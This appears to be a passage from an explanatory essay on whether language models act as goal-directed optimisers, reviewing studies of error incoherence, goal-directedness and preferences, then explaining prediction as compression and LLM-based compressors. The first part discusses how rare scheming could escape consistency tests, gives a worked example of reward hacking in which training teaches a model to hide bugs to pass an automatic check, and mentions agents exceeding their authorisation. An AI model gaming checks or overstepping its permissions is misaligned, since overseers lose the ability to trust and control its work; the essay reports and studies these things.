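Hägele and colleagues explain incoherence by treating an LLM as a dynamical system, which is anything that moves from one state to the next according to a rule, such as a pendulum or the weather. In an LLM the state is the text so far, and each new token changes it. They argue that such a system has no built-in tendency to move towards any goal. It needs training to act as an optimiser, just as it needs training to do what people intend, and nobody knows which will turn out to be more robust. The argument fits the simulator view, but it is based on how hard it is to constrain a complicated system rather than on what text contains.

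Variance builds up unless something corrects it. If every step adds an independent error with variance 1, the total variance after 100 steps is 100. A pilot avoids this by checking the compass regularly, and an AI agent could avoid it by checking its work, as long as its mistakes are reversible.

A stronger version of the argument is that systems optimising one fixed objective have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. RobertM left the reply to Claude Opus 4.5, which answered that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet LLMs do both because training is a directed search, not a random draw.

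That reply is correct, so the original argument shows only that nobody should expect an optimiser to appear without effort. But AI companies are making that effort, as RobertM noted, because they want systems that can solve hard problems over long periods. Only experiments can settle whether the effort produces a steady goal along with that ability.

### What error-incoherence can and cannot show

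RobertM's most important objection is to the ratio itself. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99.9% of its error is variance, so it counts as almost perfectly incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. Similarly, a model that passes a single test in 99 runs out of 100 has an error-incoherence of 0.99, while a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer scores 0. A very capable AI could therefore count as a "hot mess" and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

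Hägele and colleagues reply that they wanted to separate the type of error from its frequency, so that they could study what failures look like when they happen. They would count an AI that reliably schemed for its own ends as having high bias. This approach is reasonable for a set of varied tasks, but it works less well where scheming would be rare or would depend on an unusual trigger. In a test of 30 runs, a harmful act that occurs in one run out of a thousand either looks like noise or doesn't appear at all.

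The finding on length doesn't follow automatically from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, although one reader of the post thought it obvious that those mistakes would produce more incoherence. If every pass-or-fail test in a set has the same pass rate, more failures lower the ratio, so a rise has to come from failures spread more evenly across attempts. Another reader noted that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, and anyone who took one particular move as the target would record that player's skill as variance.

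One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's post and accepted part of the criticism. This author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues then renamed the measure "error incoherence". In their revised blog post, they describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and call LLMs "natively" dynamical systems, whereas the first version said flatly that LLMs are not optimisers. They also replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with a paragraph explaining that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it can show little about open-ended or hidden goals. The revised paper keeps the sentence about measure zero.

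This limit troubles Kinne (2026) more than it troubles the researchers. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, she argues that a model's outputs could drift steadily away from reality while the model still passed its standard checks, and that regulators who rely on consistency would miss the drift. (Kinne founded a company that sells a way of detecting it.) Consistent drift would show up as bias if the test questions covered it, so her objection is to the choice of questions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another reply on LessWrong, accepts the result on length but argues that a single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

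### Do models use the abilities they have?

RobertM's distinction between a lack of ability and a lack of inclination applies to any test of this kind. If a model does badly at a task, it may not be trying, or it may be trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure to tell these apart. They compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

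goal-directedness = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R\*] − E[R₀])

R is the model's score on a task, R₀ is the score from choosing actions at random, and R\* is the best score the model's abilities allow. E is the average over many runs. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. This measures how fully a model uses its abilities, so a weak model that uses them fully scores 1, even though a more capable model that makes little use of its own can score close to 0.

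The hard part is finding R\*. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts, tested the model on each part by itself, and used the results in 10,000 simulations of how well it ought to do on the whole. All the tasks involved three to five blocks of different heights in a simulated world:

- in *information gathering*, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument as often as it likes;
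- in *cognitive effort*, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible;
- in *plan and execute*, it also has to build those towers, while one action in five goes astray and a random passage from Wikipedia interrupts it about as often;
- the *combined* task is the same again, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They estimated a block's height quite well when that was the whole task, but when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, they took fewer measurements and worked from worse estimates. Prompts that urged them to try hard helped only a little. Each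 model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a real property of the model.

A classical optimising agent given these tasks would score 1 by definition, so most of these LLMs were not behaving like such an agent. There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Keeping several subtasks in view at once may itself be an ability that testing each part in isolation would miss. The models are also old, and two of the newest tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came so close to full goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues could not be sure these models fell short. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult.

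### Looking inside a model as it navigates

Behaviour can also mislead because a model may act sensibly on an inaccurate representation of its surroundings. If it represents a maze's exit as being on the left, walking left counts as pursuing the goal even when the exit is on the right. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied both what a model did and what its internal representations contained, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk through a maze one step at a time, with the whole maze shown in text characters.

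The team generated ten random mazes for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each maze. They compared its steps with the shortest route, which a standard search program can calculate. The model made more wrong moves in larger and denser mazes. But reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and exit, made no significant difference to performance. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

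The next mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got out every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal, so it could handle a subgoal that served the main one. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards it. A third maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the exit in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key.

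A classical optimising agent whose only goal was to reach the exit would have no reason to go after the key, but a predictor trained on human writing might well do so, because keys in stories and games nearly always have a use. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, but this is the kind of mistake we would expect if the simulator view were right. The model otherwise pursued its goal quite competently.

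Arghal and colleagues examined the network with probes, which are small programs trained to recover a particular fact, such as the position of the exit, from the numbers inside a larger network. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the exit, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its representations held less about the general layout and the longer plan, and focused on the next move.

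So the model had something like beliefs and plans, and they matched its behaviour. However, a successful probe shows that information is present in the network, which may not use it. The goal of reaching the exit also came from the prompt, so finding a map and a route inside the model doesn't show that it has a goal of its own.

### Consistent preferences

A model might reveal goals of its own through its choices when nobody has set it a task. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked LLMs to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a utility function could account for the answers. A utility function gives preferred outcomes higher numbers, so it can't fit someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. The researchers found that larger models had fewer such circular preferences and that a utility function fitted their choices better.

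This finding and the hot-mess results can both be true. Mazeika and colleagues estimated tendencies from many answers, and a model that picks one option 60% of the time has a stable tendency even though its individual answers vary a lot. A model's tendencies can therefore become more orderly while its errors on long tasks stay erratic.

The orderly preferences are hard to interpret. A model that has to choose will pick an option even if it has no preference. Larger models are also better at staying in character, and a character with settled opinions gives consistent answers. Most importantly, a utility function fitted to a model's answers only describes those answers. A classical agent uses its utility function to decide what to do, but a questionnaire can't show that a model will work towards the outcomes it chose, or give up anything to get them.

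### What reinforcement learning may change

Training on task rewards could make a model more like an optimising agent. In the appendix to the hot-mess paper, Hägele and colleagues plotted accuracy against size for three kinds of Qwen3 model: base models, models trained to follow instructions, and models with reasoning switched on, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose much more steeply with size in the reasoning models, and the researchers concluded that scale and reinforcement learning multiply each other's effects. But only the reasoning models could write out their working before they answered, which may explain part of the difference. Accuracy can also improve without any change in what a model is trying to do.

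Whether reinforcement learning makes a model's errors more consistent should depend on the reward. Training on a reward that matches what people want reduces both consistent and inconsistent errors, but doesn't directly control which kind remains. Training on a faulty reward can make errors more consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fixes a software bug properly in 40% of its attempts, and that the automatic check also accepts a trick that only hides the bug. If training on that check teaches the model to use the trick 99% of the time, proper fixes fall to 1%, and by the earlier arithmetic, error-incoherence falls from 0.4 to 0.01. The model now fails in the same way nearly every time, much as an agent with the wrong goal would.

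Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe their tasks had hardly any of the second kind. They worry that where developers specify objectives badly, the second kind would become the main source of error as models improve, because better training reduces the other sources but not this one.

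In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which their AI agents exceeded their authorisation. A single incident can't show whether an agent was consistently pursuing a goal or did this by chance. To find out, investigators would have to recreate the situation many times and count how often the agent did the same thing.

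## Why predicting text well is the same as compressing it

Any model that assigns probabilities to the next symbol can also compress text without loss, and the length of the compressed text is the log-loss that prediction training minimises. The claim that language models synthesise knowledge starts from this undisputed mathematical identity, but it is far less certain how much the identity implies about knowledge.

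### From probabilities to bits

A code replaces each symbol with a codeword made of 0s and 1s. If no codeword forms the beginning of another, a reader can tell where each one ends. Short codewords are expensive, however, because once "0" stands for one symbol, every other codeword has to start with 1. Kraft's inequality gives the exact limit. If symbol x has a codeword of ℓ(x) bits, then

Σₓ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1

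A one-bit codeword therefore uses half the budget, a two-bit codeword a quarter and a three-bit codeword an eighth. Probabilities also add to 1, so a coder can give each symbol a share of the budget equal to the probability p that the model predicts for it, which corresponds to a codeword of −log₂ p bits.

These costs add up along a text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

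−log₂ P(x₁ … x_N) = Σₜ −log₂ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Dividing by N gives the average log-loss L. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that the standard way of training a language model therefore already trains it to compress as much as it can.

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three symbols that actually came next. Encoding those symbols would take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A model that treats eight symbols as equally likely would need 3 bits for each, or 9 in total. Bad predictions can be worse than none, since a model that gave each of the three symbols a probability of 1/32 would need 15 bits.

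Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that no code can have an average length below the entropy of its source, which is the average of −log₂ p under the true probabilities. For the dispatchers who took the back road seven times in ten, this minimum is the 0.88 bits calculated earlier, and a model with the wrong probabilities needs more bits. Ordinary prose also has a minimum above zero, because a writer can usually continue a sentence in more than one way. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, argue that training a model until its loss on the training text falls below this minimum makes it generalise worse. A model can only get below the minimum by memorising accidental details of that text.

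Developers usually report the loss per token, in natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the average number of bytes in a token gives bits per byte, which for plain English is the same as bits per character. A loss of 2.6 with 3.92 bytes per token is about 0.96 bits per byte. Without the division by bytes, a model that cuts text into longer tokens would look worse than it is.

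### Arithmetic coding

A codeword must have a whole number of bits, but a token's ideal length, −log₂ p bits, is seldom a whole number. A token with a probability of 0.99 should take about 0.0145 bits, yet its codeword needs at least one. A thousand such tokens would take 1,000 bits instead of about 15. Arithmetic coding, which dates from 1976, solves this by encoding the entire message as one number between 0 and 1.

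In this example, the alphabet has eight letters, a, e, h, i, n, o, s and t, the message is "ten", and the probabilities are the same as before. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in alphabetical order, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the actual letter's share, runs the model again and divides that share in the same way.

| Letter | Probability | Share taken by earlier letters of the alphabet | Interval kept | Width |
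|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 |
| e | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 1/8 |
| n | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.6875 to 0.703125 | 1/64 |

The width of the final interval is the product of the three probabilities. Every binary number that begins 0.101100 lies inside that interval, so the encoder sends the six digits 101100.

The receiver has the same model and reads the digits as 0.6875. This number falls in the upper half of the first interval, which belongs to t. The receiver runs the model on "t", divides the upper half as the encoder did, and finds 0.6875 in the share for e. One more round gives n. (The two sides also need a message length or an end symbol, so that the receiver knows when to stop.)

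With less convenient probabilities, the final interval doesn't line up with a binary fraction, so the encoder has to send slightly more. The excess is less than two bits for the whole message, however long it is.

A compressor can also be used to predict text. If adding "e" to a text lengthens its compressed form by 2 bits and adding "q" lengthens it by 7, the compressor in effect assigns "e" 2⁵ = 32 times the probability of "q". Delétang and colleagues used these implied probabilities to turn ordinary compressors such as gzip into generative models.

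To compress text with an LLM, the sender and receiver need exactly the same probabilities, but two graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. This can make the receiver decode one wrong token, which changes the context for every later one. In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) present a coder that tolerates small disagreements but makes the message slightly longer.

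### From Shannon to Solomonoff

In his 1948 work, Shannon built simple language models by tallying how often letters occur in English and which letters follow which. In 1951 he used a person as the model. The person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and Shannon estimated the entropy of the text from the guesses.

Entropy is a property of a source, not of a single text. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of an individual string by the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. The first million digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the string.

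Ray Solomonoff had meanwhile (1964) turned the same idea into a method of prediction. His predictor consults every predictor q that anyone could program and gives each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length ℓ(q) in bits:

S(x) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

Short programs count for most, and a program loses influence when it predicts the data badly. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so S(x) is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives Solomonoff's bound:

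−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Solomonoff's mixture uses at most ℓ(q) more bits than predictor q to encode a text, however long the text is. If the best predictor of a text is a 10,000-bit program, then over a million characters the mixture uses at most 0.01 more bits per character than that program, even though it started with no knowledge of which program was best.

Nobody can complete the sum this method requires, because some programs never finish and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for the same reason. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that for any given formal system there is some length such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above it, although nearly all strings do. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this length is often no more than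 a few thousand bits, while leading AI models hold terabytes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is a computable substitute, which favours programs that are fast as well as short.

An LLM is also far from the ideal, because Solomonoff's bound covers a mixture of all programs and an LLM is a single program of fixed size that training finds by small adjustments. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops description-length objectives for transformers that are optimal in the limit, but this does not guarantee anything about a particular finite network.

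Marcus Hutter, a co-author of *Language Modeling Is Compression*, started the Hutter Prize in 2006. It rewards people who compress a fixed extract of English Wikipedia, now its first billion bytes, into less space than anyone before. The measured size includes the decompression program, because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole extract inside the program and submit an empty file.

### Two ways to charge for the model

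LLMs need the same rule, since a receiver without the model can't decode anything. The simplest way to charge for a model is to send its weights θ first and the data afterwards:

total = L(θ) + Σₜ −log₂ P_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here L(θ) is the number of bits the weights take up. It depends on how precisely the sender writes them, since a weight with unlimited decimal places would need an unlimited message. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) stresses that a two-part code like this has to state that precision.

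The more data a model compresses, the less its own size matters. Sending the 2-gigabyte model described earlier to compress a 1-gigabyte file makes no sense, because the model is larger than the file, but it is only 1% of the size of its 200 gigabytes of training text.

Prequential coding, also called online coding, transmits data without sending the network's weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's poor predictions. The receiver decodes the batch, both sides train on it, and the sender uses the slightly better network to encode the next batch. When the message ends, the receiver has both the data and the trained model.

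A coin example shows how this can save bits without sending any parameter. After k heads in a row and no tails, a cautious learner might give the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2), which starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Over 15 heads these probabilities multiply to 1/16, so the run takes 4 bits to encode, compared with 15 if the learner kept assuming the coin was fair.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured the difference on two collections of images with ten categories each. The receiver already had the images, so the sender only had to transmit the correct labels.

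| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten labels equally likely | 199 kilobits | 166 kilobits |
| Weights sent at 32 bits each | more than 8,600 kilobits | more than 428,000 kilobits |
| Online coding | 4.1 kilobits | 45.3 kilobits |

The networks are terrible compressors by the first accounting and excellent ones by the second. Much of the information in 32-bit weights evidently has little to do with the labels.

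Counting the bits needed to describe the model also separates learning from memorising. A large network can memorise random labels perfectly, which looks like success if the weights aren't counted. Blier and Ollivier tested this with a third kind of code, which describes the weights only as precisely as the task requires. With random labels, the total length settled at the length of the labels encoded without a model, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, the total was well below that, and about half of it was information in the weights.

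When an LLM sees each batch of text only once, ordinary training already computes the length of the online code. The loss on a batch, just before the network learns from it, is the code length needed to send that batch, and the area under the training curve is the length of the whole message.

That length greatly overstates what the network has learned, because it includes the unpredictable part of every sentence. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves this part out. A student network generates many candidate passages, and a teacher network picks which ones the student will train on. The receiver can regenerate the same candidates from a shared random seed, so the message only has to identify the teacher's choices, which takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. With this method, LLMs trained with the usual balance of size and data compressed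 to about 1 bit per weight, and larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss.

The method measures the student, which only approximates an existing model. Sending the message could also take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its length instead. They add that their code never gets shorter when a network forgets something, though networks lose facts during training.

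### From compressing to understanding

Chaitin summed up the hopeful view as "comprehension is compression". Part of it has a proof. If a model has an error rate on n independent training examples and a description of L bits, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With a million examples and δ at 1%, a model that fits in 10,000 bits can do at most 5.9 percentage points worse on new examples than on old ones. For a model that needs a million bits, the limit is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful. Qiu and colleagues used their shorter codes in a related bound for log-loss and got meaningful guarantees for LLMs with a billion weights.

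Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measured how many more bits online coding needs than coding with the finished network from the start. In the image classifiers they studied, this number had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. They acknowledge that it is still debatable whether Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, applies to networks large enough to memorise their data.

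In these results, generalising means doing as well on new data from the same source. A model could pass that test on weather reports and still be unable to predict what would happen if the ocean warmed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that prediction can require something closer to understanding. He imagined a model reading a murder mystery up to the point where the text names the culprit. The novelist probably chose the murderer first and so didn't have to work out who did it, but Sutskever argued that a model that can predict the name must have done so.

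Finzi and colleagues tested a small version of this idea. Their program generated sequences of eight symbols from a random table of transition probabilities, and they showed a network each sequence along with only part of its table. The program only looked up entries in the table, but the network learned both to look them up and to infer the missing ones from the sequence. Training a network to predict data can therefore teach it skills that the program generating the data lacks, as Yudkowsky's argument about hash functions implied.

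But solving the mystery barely lowers a model's loss. If there are eight equally plausible suspects, knowing the murderer saves 3 bits. A novel of 450,000 characters takes 450,000 bits at 1 bit per character, so the solution improves the score by less than a thousandth of 1%. A model could save as many bits by predicting the author's commas slightly better. Every bit counts the same in the loss, whether it identifies a murderer, the dose of a drug or the choice between "begin" and "start". For the same reason, training on task rewards might make a model much more useful without making it a better compressor.

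*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that the valuable part of an answer can take very few bits. A small Claude model, Haiku, attempted problems and then asked the larger Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. On problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% of its answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. A full written answer would have taken thousands of bits rather than ten. However, much of the improvement did not depend on Opus. On one set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23.3% of its answers with Opus's replies and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition problems, it did better answering its own questions.

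### What a limited learner can extract

A short code may also be useless as an explanation. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into millions of digits, so the digits have a short description. But an observer who doesn't have the seed would need an infeasible amount of computing time to find any pattern in them. Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures don't capture this because neither limits how much computation the observer can do.

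Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity to take account of that limit. They consider only programs P that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that gives the shortest two-part description of the data X:

P\* = the program that minimises |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

The length of this program, |P\*|, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer. The researchers proved that, if secure pseudorandom generators exist, the output of such a generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

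The team illustrated the distinction with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. Any of the 256 possible rules can be specified in only 8 bits. The team trained language models to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 makes repetitive patterns, and the models learned it almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. They improved slowly but kept improving on rule 54, which gave the highest epiplexity.

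Another experiment with rule 54 is direct evidence against equating compression with understanding. Networks that predicted the final row in a single step seemed to learn more and more about the patterns that move across the row and what happens when they collide. With enough computing power, a network that worked through the steps one by one suddenly gave the shortest description, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. That network only applied the rule and didn't need the concepts a person would use to explain the result. The researchers think this is uncommon with natural data, where no such short rule is within reach.

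Loss can also be a poor guide to which training data is more useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and one with the final position first. The second format was harder to predict, so its loss was higher, but it also had higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the second format were clearly better at judging who was winning and by how much.

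Epiplexity may also help explain why training on text has proved so widely useful. In samples of web text, chess games and small images, the images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. The text had the most epiplexity, although this was still only a tiny share of its total information.

These figures are estimates from training particular networks, and the quicker of two estimation methods typically gives values several times higher than the more rigorous one. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task. Developers also can't easily train for it. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) observes that direct training would need a signal for each batch that takes little compute, and that neither estimation method naturally gives one.

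Under the theory, calculation can add a great deal of information for observers with limited time. The chess program AlphaZero learned its strategies from the rules alone, and experts can learn something from a mathematical proof even though it follows entirely from axioms they already accept. This removes one objection to the synthesis claim, that a model trained on existing text can produce nothing new because, in classical information theory, no calculation can add information to its input. Whether an LLM can produce new knowledge from its training text depends on which facts it retains and whether it can combine them.

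## How well language models compress, and what that predicts

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress by feeding the probabilities from trained LLMs to an arithmetic coder. They used a gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech. Their largest model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion weights, and Google DeepMind trained it on web text, books and code. It was not deliberately trained on images or sound, yet it compressed the photographs better than PNG, a format designed for images, and the speech better than FLAC, a format designed for sound.

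### A text model on pictures and speech

The models could process only a short stretch of data at a time, so the researchers cut all the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each piece of a photograph was a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels, and the researchers converted each pixel's brightness into a text character. There were 256 levels of brightness but only 128 available characters, so they removed the last bit of each pixel and stored it uncompressed with the model's output. They did the same with sound.

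The table gives compression rates, which are compressed size as a percentage of original size.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
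| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

The first three compressors worked on whole files here. This helps LZMA2 a great deal, since its rate for Wikipedia rises to 50.0% when it works on 2,048-byte pieces. FLAC did slightly better on pieces of speech, at 30.3%. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla rates of 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech, which are lower than those in its detailed results, but the model beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures.

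Being good at predicting text is not enough to produce this result. Delétang and colleagues trained three small transformers on just one source, 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The models compressed Wikipedia well but enlarged photographs to between 185% and 216% of their original size. Bad predictions add bits to the output, and these models had not been trained on anything like a row of pixels.

Chinchilla avoided this through in-context learning, which means picking up patterns in the input while processing it, without any change to the weights. Its compression improved as it got further into each piece. Size also mattered, as a version of Chinchilla with 1 billion weights compressed photographs to only 62.2% of their original size, which is worse than PNG.

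A large model trained on text acquires a general skill at continuing patterns, and this skill works even on data unlike its training data. Compressing images well is evidence of that skill, but much weaker evidence of knowledge about pictures. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a model can save many bits by using this regularity without representing what the photograph shows.

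### When a model pays for its own weights

Most of these figures exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 7B is 14 GB, so a gigabyte of Wikipedia compressed and sent with the model would be about 14 times as large as the original text.

If a model of size M has a compression rate r, and a conventional compressor has a rate r₀, the model pays for itself once the text reaches a size of

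D = M / (r₀ − r)

Llama 2 7B takes up 14 GB, so using it instead of LZMA2 saves space overall only beyond about 99 GB of similar text (14 / (0.230 − 0.089)). For Chinchilla 70B, the threshold is about 950 GB. Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia only 0.6 percentage points better than Llama but takes up another 126 GB, so it would save space over Llama only beyond about 21,000 GB of text.

The small transformer already compresses a single gigabyte better than LZMA2, even when its weights count towards the compressed size. It had trained on the first tenth of that gigabyte, but this gave it no unfair advantage, because anything it memorised is in the weights and so is counted. Delétang and colleagues found that every amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save in compressing the data.

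### Newer compressors and stronger rivals

Later work has obtained good results from much smaller models. *ts_zip*, by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, uses a model with 169 million weights at one byte each. By the same arithmetic, the space it saves over xz, a common compressor based on LZMA2, would make up for the model's size after only about 2.2 GB of text. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor built around a model with 135 million weights.

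Researchers usually report these results in bits per byte. An uncompressed byte has 8 bits, so Chinchilla's 8.3% is 0.664 bits per byte. The table leaves out the size of the models.

| Compressor | *Alice in Wonderland* (152 KB) | UK government report (334 KB) | Wikipedia (100 MB) | Wikipedia (1 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz | 2.55 | 1.74 | 1.99 | 1.71 |
| CMIX | 1.63 | 1.15 | 1.17 | about 0.86 |
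| ts_zip | 1.14 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Nacrith | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.94 | – |
| Chinchilla 70B | – | – | – | 0.66 |

CMIX, which Delétang and colleagues did not include, is a much stronger competitor to LLMs than LZMA2. It blends the predictions of more than 2,000 small statistical models and adjusts them as it reads the file, starting with no knowledge of the language. On short files it does much worse than the LLM-based compressors, but on a gigabyte of Wikipedia it beats ts_zip and comes fairly close to Chinchilla. This suggests that pretraining gives an LLM knowledge of English that CMIX has to build up from the file itself, and that a long enough file lets CMIX catch up. However, CMIX is extremely slow. At the speeds Tacconelli quotes, it would take between two days and three weeks to compress a gigabyte.

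How impressive LMCompress looks also depends on which compressors it is compared with. *Lossless data compression by large models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports that LMCompress produces files half the size of FLAC's for sound and JPEG-XL's for images, and a quarter the size of bz2's for text. But bz2 is a fairly weak compressor. On 100 MB of Wikipedia, CMIX already produces a file about half the size of bz2's.

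A compression rate also depends on more than the language model. Tacconelli added Nacrith's components one at a time and measured each version on a megabyte of Wikipedia. The LLM with a basic coder needed 1.82 bits per byte. That coder divided its range into 65,536 slots and had to reserve one for each of 49,152 tokens, so it wasted three-quarters of the range on tokens that were mostly very unlikely. A finer division lowered the figure to 1.30. The next big improvement, to 0.90, came from a simple table of which tokens had followed which earlier in the file. The program used the table instead of the LLM wherever the table gave one token a high probability. Tacconelli is an independent researcher measuring his own software, so these figures need confirmation, but they suggest that a compressor's score is not a reliable measure of what its LLM has learned. The LLM's own log-loss is a better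 measure.

### Whether the models had already read the test

*Alice in Wonderland* and Wikipedia are widely available online, and Tacconelli says that both texts were almost certainly in his model's training data. A model that memorised either would compress it very well without being any better at predicting new text. To check how much this mattered, Tacconelli used the technical report of the *English Indices of Deprivation 2025*, which the UK government published a year after the model's release.

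Nacrith needed 0.72 bits per byte for the report, fewer than for *Alice*. Tacconelli takes this as confirmation that memorisation isn't the main reason for its results. But the report was easier for every compressor, even xz, which memorises nothing in advance, so it is fairer to compare Nacrith with xz on each text. Nacrith had a smaller advantage over xz on the report, where its file was 42% of the size of xz's, compared with 36% for *Alice*. ts_zip's advantage also shrank, with its file going from 45% of the size of xz's for *Alice* to 55% for the report.

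Both LLM-based compressors therefore lost some of their advantage on new text, as we would expect if memorisation had helped a little with *Alice*. The difference could also come from the texts themselves, since a Victorian children's book differs greatly from a statistical manual. The manual may also not have been entirely new to the models, because its wording may overlap with earlier editions the government has published. The test makes it unlikely that memorisation explains most of the advantage, but a single document can't give a precise estimate of how much it helped.

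### Why nobody zips files this way yet

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* that a standard LLM-based compressor recovers Wikipedia text at 14.3 kilobytes a second on a powerful graphics processor, or about 19 hours per gigabyte. Arithmetic coding and moving probabilities between processors took more than two-thirds of that time. The researchers reorganised this work to make decoding up to three times faster without changing the compression rate.

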